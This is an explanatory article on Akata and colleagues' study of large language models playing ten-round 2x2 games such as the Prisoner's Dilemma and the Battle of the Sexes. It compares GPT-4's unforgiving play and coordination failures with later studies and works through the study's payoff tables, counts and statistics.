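# "Playing repeated games with large language models" (Akata et al.): what the study did and found

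## How the models were made to play, and the survey of six families of games

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), by Elif Akata, Eric Schulz and colleagues, is a study of how large language models behave when they meet the same partner several times in a row. Large language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The researchers took their method from behavioural game theory, a branch of economics in which people play simple games for points or money and economists compare their choices with those of a perfectly rational, selfish player. In this study, language models took the place of the people and played ten-round games against one another, simple programmed opponents and, in a final experiment, 195 human participants.

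The team posted *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) as a preprint on 26 May 2023. *Nature Human Behaviour* received the paper on 6 December 2023, accepted it on 12 March 2025 and published it that spring. Helmholtz Munich, a German research centre, issued a press release, *AI Meets Game Theory* (2025), on 28 May. The centre listed Akata as a doctoral candidate at its Institute for Human-Centered AI and Eric Schulz as the institute's director. The other authors, Lion Schulz, Julian Coda-Forno, Seong Joon Oh and Matthias Bethge, worked there, at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics or at the University of Tübingen.

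The preprint covered three OpenAI models. Before publication, the team added Anthropic's Claude 2 and Meta's Llama 2, ran more checks on whether prompt wording mattered, and carried out the experiment with people. The main findings stayed the same. The models did well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games that require coordination. GPT-4, the strongest of them, never cooperated again after a single defection and failed to take turns with a partner that alternated. It coordinated better when the researchers had it predict the partner's move first.

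### Payoffs, equilibria and repetition

In a 2×2 game two players each choose one of two options at the same time, and the pair of choices fixes both payoffs. A payoff matrix lists the four possible results. This is the matrix that Akata and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the row player's points first in each cell:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
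| **Cooperate** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Defect** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

Defecting earns 10 points rather than 8 if the other player cooperates, and 5 rather than 0 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore a dominant choice, meaning it earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 5 points each, when they could have got 8 each by cooperating.

The result (5, 5) is also a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. A game can have an equilibrium without any dominant choice. Bruns and Kimmich (2021), in *Archetypal games generate diverse models of power, conflict, and cooperation*, give the example of driving on the left or the right. Either side works as long as everyone picks the same one, so there are two equilibria. The Battle of the Sexes, the other game that Akata and colleagues studied closely, also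 has two equilibria, but the players disagree about which is better. One player gets 10 points if both go to the football and 7 if both go to the ballet, the other gets the reverse, and both get nothing if they go separately. Some games have no equilibrium in fixed choices. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whatever the result, the loser would have won by choosing differently.

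In a repeated game, players can react to earlier rounds and consider how their choices will affect later ones. In a finitely repeated game, they play a fixed number of rounds, here ten, and both know the number. In round ten of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player defects because there is no later round in which the partner could punish it. Both players can foresee this, so nothing they do in round nine can affect round ten, and a selfish player defects in round nine too. The same argument, called backward induction, extends back to round one. Two players who follow it finish with 50 points each, whereas steady cooperation would have earned them 80 each. The argument depends on a known last round, and without one, cooperation can benefit even a selfish player.

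### From matrix to prompt

Akata and colleagues turned each matrix into text. In the prompt, they told the model that it would play ten rounds with another player and had two options. They then used four sentences, one for each pair of choices, to state what each player would win. The options had the neutral labels F and J. Names like "cooperate" or "football" might have led a model to recognise a famous game and repeat what textbooks say about it. The standard prompt set no goal, such as collecting as many points as possible.

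In every round, each of the two models received the rules written from its own point of view, a record of both players' choices and winnings in all earlier rounds, and a question asking which option it chose. Neither saw the other's current answer. The researchers took a single token from each model (a token is the unit of text that a model produces at one step, here just the letter), added both choices and the points to the record, and sent the longer prompt for the next round. The models themselves did not change during the game, so they could learn about each other only from the record in the prompt.

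The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output, to 0. If *c* is the prompt and *p*(J | *c*) and *p*(F | *c*) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two letters, the model's choice is simply the letter with the higher probability. A player's total over *n* rounds is

*U* = π₀ + δπ₁ + δ²π₂ + … + δⁿ⁻¹πₙ₋₁,

where π is the payoff in each round and δ is a discount factor that can make later rounds count for less. Akata and colleagues set δ to 1, so a point in the last round was worth as much as a point in the first. With the randomness turned off, playing the same match again should give nearly the same moves. The spread in the survey's results thus comes from differences between games and partners, with little from chance.

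The main experiments used five models: OpenAI's GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002, Anthropic's Claude 2, and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers also tried the smaller Llama 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and two sizes each of the open models MPT and Falcon. More than 95% of the time, these models picked whichever option the prompt listed first, and the team left them out.

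### Six families, and a count that does not fit

The survey drew on a catalogue of 2×2 games that David Robinson and David Goforth published in 2005. In these games, each player ranks the four results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with no ties. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 matrices. Swapping the rows or the columns only renames the options, so every game appears four times and there are 576 ÷ 4 = 144 different games.

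Akata and colleagues sorted them into six families:

- **Win–win** games have a result that is good for both players, provided each picks the corresponding option.
- Games in the **Prisoner's Dilemma family** lead self-interested players to an equilibrium that is worse for both than some other result.
- In **unfair** games one player can always come out ahead by playing properly.
- **Cyclic** games, such as Matching Pennies, have no dominant choices and no equilibrium in fixed choices.
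- **Biased** games favour one player or the other, depending on where they settle. The Battle of the Sexes belongs here.
- In **second-best** games both players do better by jointly settling for their second-best result.

Every model played every other model and itself, in both seats, and the article gives a total of 1,224 games. That total cannot be right for five models, because they make 25 ordered pairings and 1,224 is not a multiple of 25. Playing all 144 games would have required 3,600 matches. Three models make nine ordered pairings, and both 1,224 (9 × 136) and the count for each family are multiples of nine. The 2023 version, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had three models and the same total and family counts, and the published article still has the phrase "the three LLMs" at this point. Most likely the total is left over from 2023 and nobody updated it when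 the two new models were added.

This still leaves 136 games, although both versions give 144 elsewhere. A quarter of the 144 games, or 36, are win–win games, where both players' favourite results fall in the same cell, and an eighth, or 18, have no equilibrium in fixed choices. Both numbers match the reported counts after division by nine, so the missing eight games must belong to the other four families. They may be missing only from the count, because the significance tests in the published article have 287 degrees of freedom, which means 288 paired values, or one for each of the two seats in 144 games. Even if the team never ran the eight games, leaving them out could change an overall average by a few hundredths at most.

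### The scores

For each game, the researchers divided the points a model won by the most it could have won if both players had acted entirely in its favour. The table gives the average scores, the reported number of matches, and that number divided by nine.

| Family | Matches reported | ÷ 9 | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | 324 | 36 | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
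| Prisoner's Dilemma family | 63 | 7 | 0.731 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Unfair | 171 | 19 | 0.641 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Cyclic | 162 | 18 | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
| Biased | 396 | 44 | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.798 |
| Second-best | 108 | 12 | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.692 | 0.763 |
| Overall | 1,224 | 136 | 0.697 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.839 | 0.854 |

GPT-4 came first in every family, but its lead was tiny in three of them. It beat text-davinci-002 by 0.004 in win–win games, Claude 2 by 0.004 in biased games and text-davinci-003 by 0.003 in unfair games. Its overall lead was statistically significant against all four other models. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It was 0.20 against Claude 2, 0.37 against text-davinci-003, 0.43 against Llama 2 and 0.70 against text-davinci-002.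 The last figure looks wrong, because the reported test statistic of 8.45 over 288 pairs corresponds to an effect of about 0.50, while 0.70 would fit 144 pairs.

The 288 also includes some double counting. The catalogue lists an asymmetric game and its mirror image as two games, so a model that plays both roles in every game faces each decision problem twice. Counting each problem once would divide the test statistics by about 1.4. The smallest, from the comparison with Claude 2, would drop from 3.34 to about 2.4, which is still significant by the usual standard.

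A more serious worry is that the one-token answer gave the models no room to reason. In *TMGBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave later models all 144 games as single-round problems and asked for the Nash equilibria, accepting only exact answers. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, got 52% right when told to answer directly and 80% when told to reason first. The smaller GPT-4o mini got 15% and 74%. The instruction made almost no difference to newer reasoning models. OpenAI's o3-mini scored about 93% either way, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B about 99%. These results make it likely that the format held the older models back, but they can't be used to correct the table above, because finding an equilibrium is a different task from playing ten rounds with a partner.

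Wang and colleagues also rewrote the games as stories about business, law, transport and other subjects. Several models, including o3-mini, became less accurate, even though the payoffs had the same structure. Neutral labels such as F and J keep textbook associations out of an experiment, but a model's play with them may be a poor guide to what it does in a situation with people and stakes.

### What the score measures

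The score compares a player's own points with the most that player could have won if the partner had always made the most generous choice. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, that maximum is 100 points over ten rounds. Two players who cooperate throughout get 80 points each, a score of 0.8. If one of them defects in every round while the other keeps cooperating, the defector's score rises to a perfect 1.0 and the cooperator's falls to 0, while their combined total drops from 160 points to 100. Akata and colleagues found it surprising that the models did well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family, since people find these games hard, but a high score there can come from cooperating or from exploiting a cooperative partner, and the table doesn't show which.

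Comparing one family with another is even harder, because the families differ in how much there is to win. In a win–win game both players can score 1.0. In the Battle of the Sexes the two players can earn at most 17 points a round between them, while scoring 1.0 each would take 20, so their scores cannot average more than 0.85, whether they take turns or always do what one of them prefers. In a second-best game with payoffs from 1 to 4, two players who settle on the second-best result get 3 points each, a score of 0.75. GPT-4's 0.763 in second-best games is its lowest score in any family, but it is slightly above that 0.75, while its 0.992 in win–win games is slightly below the 1.0 both players could get. With payoffs from 1 to 4, even a player who gets its worst result in every round scores 0.25.

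Games within a family also differ in how much the players can score. The five models' scores in the Prisoner's Dilemma family average 0.818. Two players of the Prisoner's Dilemma itself cannot average more than 0.8 with the payoffs above, or 0.75 with payoffs from 1 to 4, so some other games in the family must allow a higher average. The overall row also depends on how many games each family contains. GPT-4's overall score of 0.854 is closer to the average of its six family scores weighted by number of games (0.856) than to their plain average (0.844). Win–win and biased games together make up almost 60% of the games.

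The table supports the finding of weak coordination least. Akata and colleagues in one place describe biased games as those where the players earn more by choosing the same option but prefer different ones, as in the Battle of the Sexes. However, only 18 of the 144 games in the catalogue have two equilibria, and in half of those both players prefer the same one. That leaves nine games in which the players have to settle on one of two equilibria but prefer different ones. The biased family has 44 games, so most of them must pose some other problem, and GPT-4's score of 0.798 there is little evidence of whether it could coordinate. That evidence has to come from the Battle of the Sexes itself, which the researchers went on to examine round by round, together with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

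## Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation that ended after one defection

Akata and colleagues examined the Prisoner's Dilemma more closely, using the payoff matrix given earlier. The five models played ten-round games against one another, against copies of themselves and against three simple programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and a defect-once opponent that defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. The researchers included the defect-once opponent to see whether a model would start cooperating again with a partner that had defected only once.

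These are GPT-4's results in the first seat, from the published heat maps:

| Partner | Rounds in which GPT-4 defected | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 80 |
| Always defects | 9 | 45 |
| Defects once | 9 | 90 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 43 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 80 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8 | 83 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 80 |

GPT-4 never defected against the four partners that never defected themselves, including its own copy. Against the defect-once opponent it cooperated in round one, got 0 points, and then defected in all nine remaining rounds while the program cooperated. That brought GPT-4 0 + 9 × 10 = 90 points and left the program with the 10 it had won at the start. Other players in the study handled the same opponent differently:

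| Play against the defect-once opponent | Own points | Opponent's points | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect in every round (the constant defector) | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Cooperate once, then always defect (GPT-4) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Retaliate once, then cooperate (text-davinci-003) | 74 | 74 | 148 |
| Cooperate in every round (Llama 2, text-davinci-002) | 72 | 82 | 154 |

GPT-4's play reduced the players' combined score by about a third compared with immediate forgiveness, but did not lower its own score. GPT-4 could have scored higher only by defecting from the first round.

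Defecting in every round after the first scores unusually well against this opponent, because it keeps cooperating whatever the other player does. If the partner had instead defected in round one and then copied GPT-4's previous move, cooperating from round two onwards would still have earned GPT-4 72 points. Defecting from round two onwards would have earned only 50: 10 in round two and 5 in each of the last eight rounds.

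### Grim trigger, and how selfish it is

Game theorists call a strategy grim trigger if it cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects. GPT-4's results fit this strategy in seven of the eight matches. The exception is the match with Claude 2, where GPT-4 cooperated three times and scored 43. Those figures are possible only with one round of mutual cooperation, two in which GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected, and seven of mutual defection. A strict grim-trigger player would cooperate in a round where the other player defects at most once. With the seats swapped, the same calculation gives three such rounds. GPT-4 therefore sometimes cooperated again after a defection, though never with the defect-once opponent.

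As Akata and colleagues say, GPT-4's continual defection after its partner defects is the equilibrium policy for a game of known length, but its strategy as a whole is not. In every Nash equilibrium of this ten-round game, both players defect in every round. Two grim-trigger players would cooperate throughout and get 80 points each, but either could get 82 by defecting only in round ten.

The researchers also call GPT-4 "particularly unforgiving and selfish". "Unforgiving" fits its game with the defect-once opponent, but "selfish" fits less well. A selfish player would have taken advantage of the partners that never defected, as Claude 2 and text-davinci-003 did. Against the constant cooperator, each of them cooperated once, defected nine times and scored 98 points, while GPT-4 scored 80. This difference also affects GPT-4's ranking. The researchers write that GPT-4 generally plays better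 than all other agents, but this is true only when the other players are pooled. GPT-4 averaged 72.6 points over its eight matches in the first seat, compared with 78.9 for Claude 2 and 80 for the program that always defected.

In the Helmholtz Munich press release, Eric Schulz said that the AI sometimes seemed "almost too rational for its own good". The Prisoner's Dilemma scores are hard to reconcile with this, because GPT-4 earned more by retaliating against the defect-once opponent than it would have by forgiving it. GPT-4 also fell short of the textbook standard of rationality, since it cooperated to the end with partners it could safely have exploited in the last round.

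### What changed GPT-4's play and what did not

A model's choices can depend on small changes in wording, so the researchers repeated the defect-once game with variations. They shuffled the order of the options, replaced F and J with other pairs of letters, and gave the payoffs in dollars or coins instead of points. Both players cooperated in at most one round in ten, except in two of the versions with coins. The article does not explain these exceptions. The researchers also tried two cover stories, explicit goals, longer games and payoffs described in words, and reported that GPT-4 remained reluctant to forgive.

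GPT-4 might have failed to notice that its partner had gone back to cooperating. To test this, the researchers told it in advance that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds, which is the best possible reply and earns 95 points. This is the strongest evidence for calling it selfish. GPT-4 could exploit a cooperative partner when it was told the partner's plan, but it never exploited the constant cooperator, whose plan it would have had to infer from earlier rounds.

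Another hint had the opposite effect. When Akata and colleagues told GPT-4 that the other player could make mistakes, it began to cooperate again. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber had found that people also forgive more readily if they know that other players sometimes make mistakes, but their participants played games without a fixed end, where forgiving can increase a player's total score. Against the defect-once opponent, a player who goes back to cooperating gets 2 fewer points each round and gives the opponent 8 more. Since one hint changed GPT-4's behavior, its continued defection is hard to see as a fixed trait of the model.

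GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, where defecting is always the better choice for a selfish player. The researchers suggest that it may lack a mechanism for backward induction. They also tried games that could end after any round with a stated probability. *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal, Mallela and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study's supplement shows GPT-4 defecting in every round of these games, even when the chance of stopping was very small.

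Game theory suggests nearly the reverse. A grim-trigger player that defects against another gains 2 points immediately (10 instead of 8) but loses 3 in each later round (5 instead of 8). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for two such players whenever the chance of another round is at least 40%. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so GPT-4's choice was not a mistake in itself. But GPT-4 cooperated when the game had a known end, where cooperation cannot be an equilibrium, and stopped cooperating when the end was uncertain, where it can be one.

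### Asking newer models for a whole strategy

One match shows what a player does against one partner, and many different strategies could produce the same moves. Pal and colleagues therefore asked models directly what they would do in each situation that could arise. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5. Each model got the rules of a Prisoner's Dilemma with neutral labels and a length of "several rounds". The payoffs were 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one player defected. The researchers then asked for a choice in the first round and after each of the four possible results of the previous round. They put each question 50 times, and these are the numbers of cooperative answers:

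| Situation | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 50 | 41 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Both cooperated | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the partner defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Only the model defected | 50 | 1 | 0 | 27 | 49 |
| Both defected | 50 | 21 | 0 | 50 | 28 |

GPT-4o's answers matched grim trigger exactly. Claude Sonnet 4's matched Forgiver, which defects only in the round after the partner alone has defected. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats its last choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. GPT-5 fell between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift. Llama 3.3 resembled generous tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move but lets some defections pass. The researchers used settings that keep randomness low, so 50 identical answers are more like one answer repeated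 than answers from 50 different players.

The first two strategies lead to very different scores against the defect-once opponent. Pal and colleagues did not run this match, but the models' answers in their study and the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used are enough to calculate the result. Both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cooperate in round one and get 0 points, then defect in round two and get 10. By round three, each has just been the only player to defect. GPT-4o keeps defecting and finishes with 90 points to the opponent's 10. Claude Sonnet 4 returns to cooperation, and both players finish with 74.

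Pal and colleagues also asked for choices based on the last two rounds, with the same result. When the partner had defected and the model had then retaliated, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated 50 times out of 50, GPT-5 did so 25 times and GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o would thus probably repeat GPT-4's result, while several other models would not. Pal and colleagues also summarise an evolutionary tournament by Payne and Alloui-Cros, in which a Claude model that could see up to 20 earlier rounds played forgivingly. The forgiveness therefore doesn't come only from asking about isolated situations.

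The researchers also had the models play real ten-round games, one for each of the 15 possible pairings. When the prompt gave the length as at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When it gave the length as exactly ten, only GPT-5 defected, and only in the last round. Other models could also see the advantage of defecting. Asked about a single game with no further rounds, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected all 50 times and Gemini 2.5 Pro 42 times. But only GPT-5 applied the same reasoning to round ten, which is in effect a single game, and it did not extend that reasoning to earlier rounds, as full backward induction would require. Since no model defected before the last round, these games could not test forgiveness.

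All these strategies depended heavily on the instructions. With the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" added, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o never cooperated in the first round. Claude Sonnet 4 also defected in every later situation, and the other two cooperated only occasionally after mutual cooperation. With "Think about fair outcomes", GPT-4o dropped its grim trigger and cooperated 50 times out of 50 after retaliating. Llama 3.3 switched from its generous strategy to grim trigger when the researchers added a sentence with no moral content, which said that the game would end with a probability of 1% after each round. GPT-4o continued to cooperate in the first round and after mutual cooperation at every stopping probability up to 50%, unlike GPT-4 in the earlier study.

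### Twenty-five models and a measure of forgiveness

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. The prompt followed the format of Akata and colleagues and also stated the number of rounds. Unlike Akata and colleagues, Affonso set the temperature to 1, so that answers varied, and let the models write out their reasoning rather than answer with a single token.

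The average cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These rates cover ten games, only four of which are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The others include public goods games, in which players contribute to a shared pot, and a game about whether to go to a crowded bar.

The two extremes also come from different experiments. Sixteen models, most of them cheaper, played one another and a set of programs, with five trials per combination of game and opponent. Nine frontier models, the most capable in the sample, played only the programs, with one trial per combination. Part of the gap between GPT-5 Nano and Claude Opus 4.6 may therefore exist because they faced different opponents. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% to 56.8% in the first group and from 23.0% to 71.5% in the second. Both ranges are still very wide, so models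 of early 2026 had no typical level of cooperation.

Behaviour in the last round varied just as much:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

People usually cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round of such games, according to Affonso. GPT-4's failure to change its play at the end was not typical of later models. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost always defected in the last round, when nobody could punish them, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often as in the round before.

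To examine grudges, Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated right after its opponent had cooperated and right after its opponent had defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after cooperation and 4.5% of the time after defection. The corresponding rates were 83.6% and 0.3% for Gemini 3 Flash, and 77.5% and 2.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. Affonso calls the two Gemini models grudge-holders and likens their play to grim trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 counts as a strict reciprocator, close to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the partner's last move.

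The second percentage cannot distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because both defect every time the opponent has just defected and so both score 0%. When the opponent goes back to cooperating, tit-for-tat cooperates again, while grim trigger keeps defecting. Against the defect-once opponent, Claude Sonnet 4's forgiving strategy and GPT-4o's grim trigger would both defect in round two, the only round that follows a defection by the opponent. The grudge appears only in rounds three to ten, which all follow cooperation by the opponent. Affonso's first percentage combines such rounds with those from many games in which the opponent had never defected. Finding a permanent grudge would require separating out the rounds in which the opponent had defected earlier and since returned to cooperation.

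The dividing line also depends on only a few rounds. Claude Opus 4.6's 4.5% is 8 rounds out of 179, and Gemini 3 Pro's 2.8% is 5 out of 181. GPT-4.1, at 1.5%, meets Affonso's criteria for a grudge-holder but appears in the table as a strict reciprocator. Affonso acknowledges that one trial per combination limits the precision for individual frontier models. Averaging over dozens of games makes overall cooperation rates more reliable, but a single match with the randomness turned up cannot establish how a model responds to a particular opponent.

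Results for the same model can differ sharply between studies. In Affonso's games, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated slightly less often after its partner cooperated (14.3%) than after its partner defected (22.2%). Pal and colleagues found that the same model cooperated in 99 of 100 answers after a partner's cooperation. The two studies differed in games, temperature and room for reasoning, and any of these could explain the gap. Results for the older Llama 2 were more consistent. In the study by Akata and colleagues, it cooperated in all ten rounds even with a player that always defected. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, also found that Llama 2, like Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, was more inclined to cooperate overall than people are in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

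## Battle of the Sexes: predicting the other player without adapting

Unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Battle of the Sexes has no dominant choice, so a player cannot choose well without taking its partner into account. These are the payoffs that Akata and colleagues used, with the row player's points first:

| | Other player chooses football | Other player chooses ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Football** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
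| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

The models again saw only letters, here J for football and F for ballet.

### Why people take turns

Besides the two equilibria in which the players match, the game has a third, in which both choose at random. *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems* (Lau and Mui, 2005) gives a formula for it. With these payoffs, each player picks its own favourite with probability 10/17 (59%). The two then match only 48% of the time and average 4.1 points a round, less than the 7 a player would get by always giving way to a partner who insists on its favourite. People who play the game only once also often fail to match, and *Normative conflict and history dependence* cites experiments in which up to 60% of choices did so.

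If the game is repeated, the players can alternate between football and ballet, which gives each of them an average of 8.5 points a round. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa suggested in 1957 that players would settle into this pattern after some initial competition, even if they could not talk. Lau and Mui worked out a turn-taking strategy for a game with no fixed end. The players choose at random until they pick the same event, then alternate between the two events every round. The prospect of taking turns also makes them less insistent at the start, because the player who misses out first gets their favourite in the next round. For players who value future points almost as much as present ones, the formula puts the probability of choosing one's favourite at about 52%, compared with 59% in a single game.

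Turn-taking is an equilibrium even in a game of ten rounds, although Akata and colleagues write that it is "not a straightforward equilibrium". If the partner will alternate regardless, a player who departs from the pattern in any round gets 0 in that round and gains nothing later. Backward induction undermines cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not turn-taking here, because turn-taking needs no threat of punishment.

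Laboratory experiments support Luce and Raiffa's guess. According to Zhao (2021), in *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, people often coordinate by alternating between the two equilibria when a game is played in separate rounds. Andalman and Kemp (2004), in *Alternation in the repeated Battle of the Sexes*, describe the same pattern in experiments by Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey, and add that standard models of learning cannot account for it. Arifovic and Ledyard (2018), in *Learning to Alternate*, report that pairs commonly either alternate or quickly settle on one of the two equilibria and stay there.

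### GPT-4's matches

The five models again played one another, copies of themselves and three simple programs. One program always chose football, one always chose ballet, and the third alternated between them each round, starting with the option its partner preferred. The table gives the number of rounds, out of ten, in which GPT-4 and its partner made the same choice. GPT-4 preferred football as player 1 and ballet as player 2.

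| Partner | GPT-4 in first seat | GPT-4 in second seat |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses GPT-4's favourite | 10 | 10 |
| Always chooses the other option | 6 | 0 |
| Alternates | 5 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 10 | 0 |
| text-davinci-002 | 10 | 1 |
| Claude 2 | 5 | 2 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4 | 6 | 6 |

GPT-4's perfect results with Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 are little evidence of its ability to coordinate. As second player, both models chose football in every round, even though ballet was worth more to them, so GPT-4 matched them by choosing its own preferred option. When the positions were swapped, GPT-4 preferred ballet but the other two still chose football, and they almost never matched.

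GPT-4 sometimes gave way to a partner that never changed its choice. As Player 1, it chose ballet in six of ten rounds with a program that always chose ballet, earning 42 points. As Player 2, it faced a program that always chose football, but it never chose football itself and earned nothing. The two situations are strategically identical. They differ only in which letter stands for GPT-4's preferred option and in the order of the payoffs in the prompt, so whether GPT-4 gave way depended partly on how the game was presented.

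GPT-4 matched the alternating program's choice in five of the ten rounds, both as the first player and as the second. As the first player, GPT-4 chose football in every round, while the program chose football in the odd rounds and ballet in the even ones. GPT-4 got 5 × 10 = 50 points and the program got 5 × 7 = 35. If GPT-4 had followed the pattern, each would have earned 5 × 10 + 5 × 7 = 85.

The alternating opponent is only a rough stand-in for a person, because it keeps alternating whatever its partner does. Two copies of it would fail to match in all ten rounds, since each starts with the other's favourite and then switches every round. People who take turns first have to synchronise their choices. For GPT-4, however, the fixed pattern made the problem easier, because the opponent's next move was always predictable.

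### Why stubbornness cost GPT-4 its own points

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 raised its own score by continuing to defect against the opponent that defected only once. In the Battle of the Sexes, a player that chooses football when its partner chooses ballet earns 0 points instead of the 7 it would earn by also choosing ballet. GPT-4 lost 35 points this way, and its partner lost 50. Even a player concerned only with its own score should have followed the partner's pattern.

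Insisting can make sense if it teaches the partner to give in, because GPT-4 would then get 10 points in every remaining round. But GPT-4 loses 7 points each time it refuses and gains only 3 each time the partner later gives up its turn. If the partner had given in for good after one refusal, in round two, GPT-4 would have finished with 90 points, 5 more than by taking turns. If it had taken two refusals, GPT-4 would have finished with 80, 5 fewer than by taking turns. After the second refusal, in round four, refusing again would lose more points than it could gain, but GPT-4 kept refusing until round ten.

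The researchers repeated their wording checks from the Prisoner's Dilemma. With every combination of letters and currencies, GPT-4 chose its favourite every time and matched the other player in half the rounds. It also failed to alternate when they shuffled the order of the options or presented the game as a cooking competition or a collaborative project. They then changed the payoffs step by step until the player who had preferred football preferred ballet. GPT-4 still didn't alternate, but it switched to whichever option now paid it more, so it was responding to the payoffs and not just repeating a letter, which is what Llama 2 seems to have done. GPT-4's failure with the alternating opponent is therefore well established, but these checks don't explain why it gave way to a partner that always chose the same option when it played as one player but not as the other.

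### Two tests of prediction

To check whether GPT-4 had missed the alternation, Akata and colleagues tested in two ways whether it could predict the other player's next move. In the first test, they asked for predictions while GPT-4 was playing the game, and these followed the alternation correctly from round five onwards. In the second, they presented the record of GPT-4's own match with the alternating opponent as a game between two other players, and asked GPT-4 to predict the second player's next move. These predictions were correct from round three onwards.

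By round three, the program has made only two moves, one of each option, which would fit many patterns. A correct prediction for that round could be partly luck, but luck can't explain correct predictions in every later round. As a player, GPT-4 needed to see four moves, or two full cycles, before it predicted correctly. If it had acted on its predictions from round five, it would have matched the program in eight rounds and earned 71 points instead of 50.

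The tests show that GPT-4 could extract the information it needed from the prompt. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the pattern was too hard to spot. But the model's answers alone don't show why it failed to use the pattern when choosing its own move. It may have predicted its partner's next move only when asked to, or it may have predicted the move every time but given it too little weight.

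The tests also do not settle whether GPT-4 has a theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. The alternating opponent has no beliefs or intentions, and continuing a sequence such as J, F, J, F is close to what language models learn to do in training, so a model could pass both tests without representing another player's mind. Failing to alternate is equally weak evidence that it lacks this ability, because a player needs only the predicted move to choose the best reply. Akata and colleagues compare the gap between prediction and action with findings on autistic children, who can also perform differently on social and non-social versions of the same problem. This similarity in results does not show that the causes are alike.

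The one-token answer may explain part of the gap. GPT-4 could predict the other player's move by continuing the sequence, but to choose well it also had to find the best reply to that move before producing a single letter. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o was much more accurate when it reasoned first, and GPT-4 itself coordinated better when it wrote down a prediction before choosing. But finding the best reply is very easy here, since it only means copying the predicted move. GPT-4 also gave way to the constant ballet player in at least one seat with the same one-token answers, so the format probably made adapting harder but not impossible.

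### Later models and the same payoffs

Affonso used the same payoffs in 2026, added a version with the two players' preferences swapped, and let the models write out their reasoning before they chose. The fixed opponents were again one that always chose the first option, one that always chose the second, and one that alternated. Across the 25 models, the coordination rate (the share of rounds in which both players made the same choice) ranged from 0.62 to 0.85. Affonso concludes that models have converged on similar coordination behaviour.

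These rates pool six games, and only two are versions of the Battle of the Sexes. Two others are stag hunts, in which both players do best by choosing the same risky option. The fifth is a focal-point game, in which the players try to pick the same obvious answer. The sixth is Matching Pennies, where good play produces matches only half the time, so a model that played all six games well would still score below 1.0.

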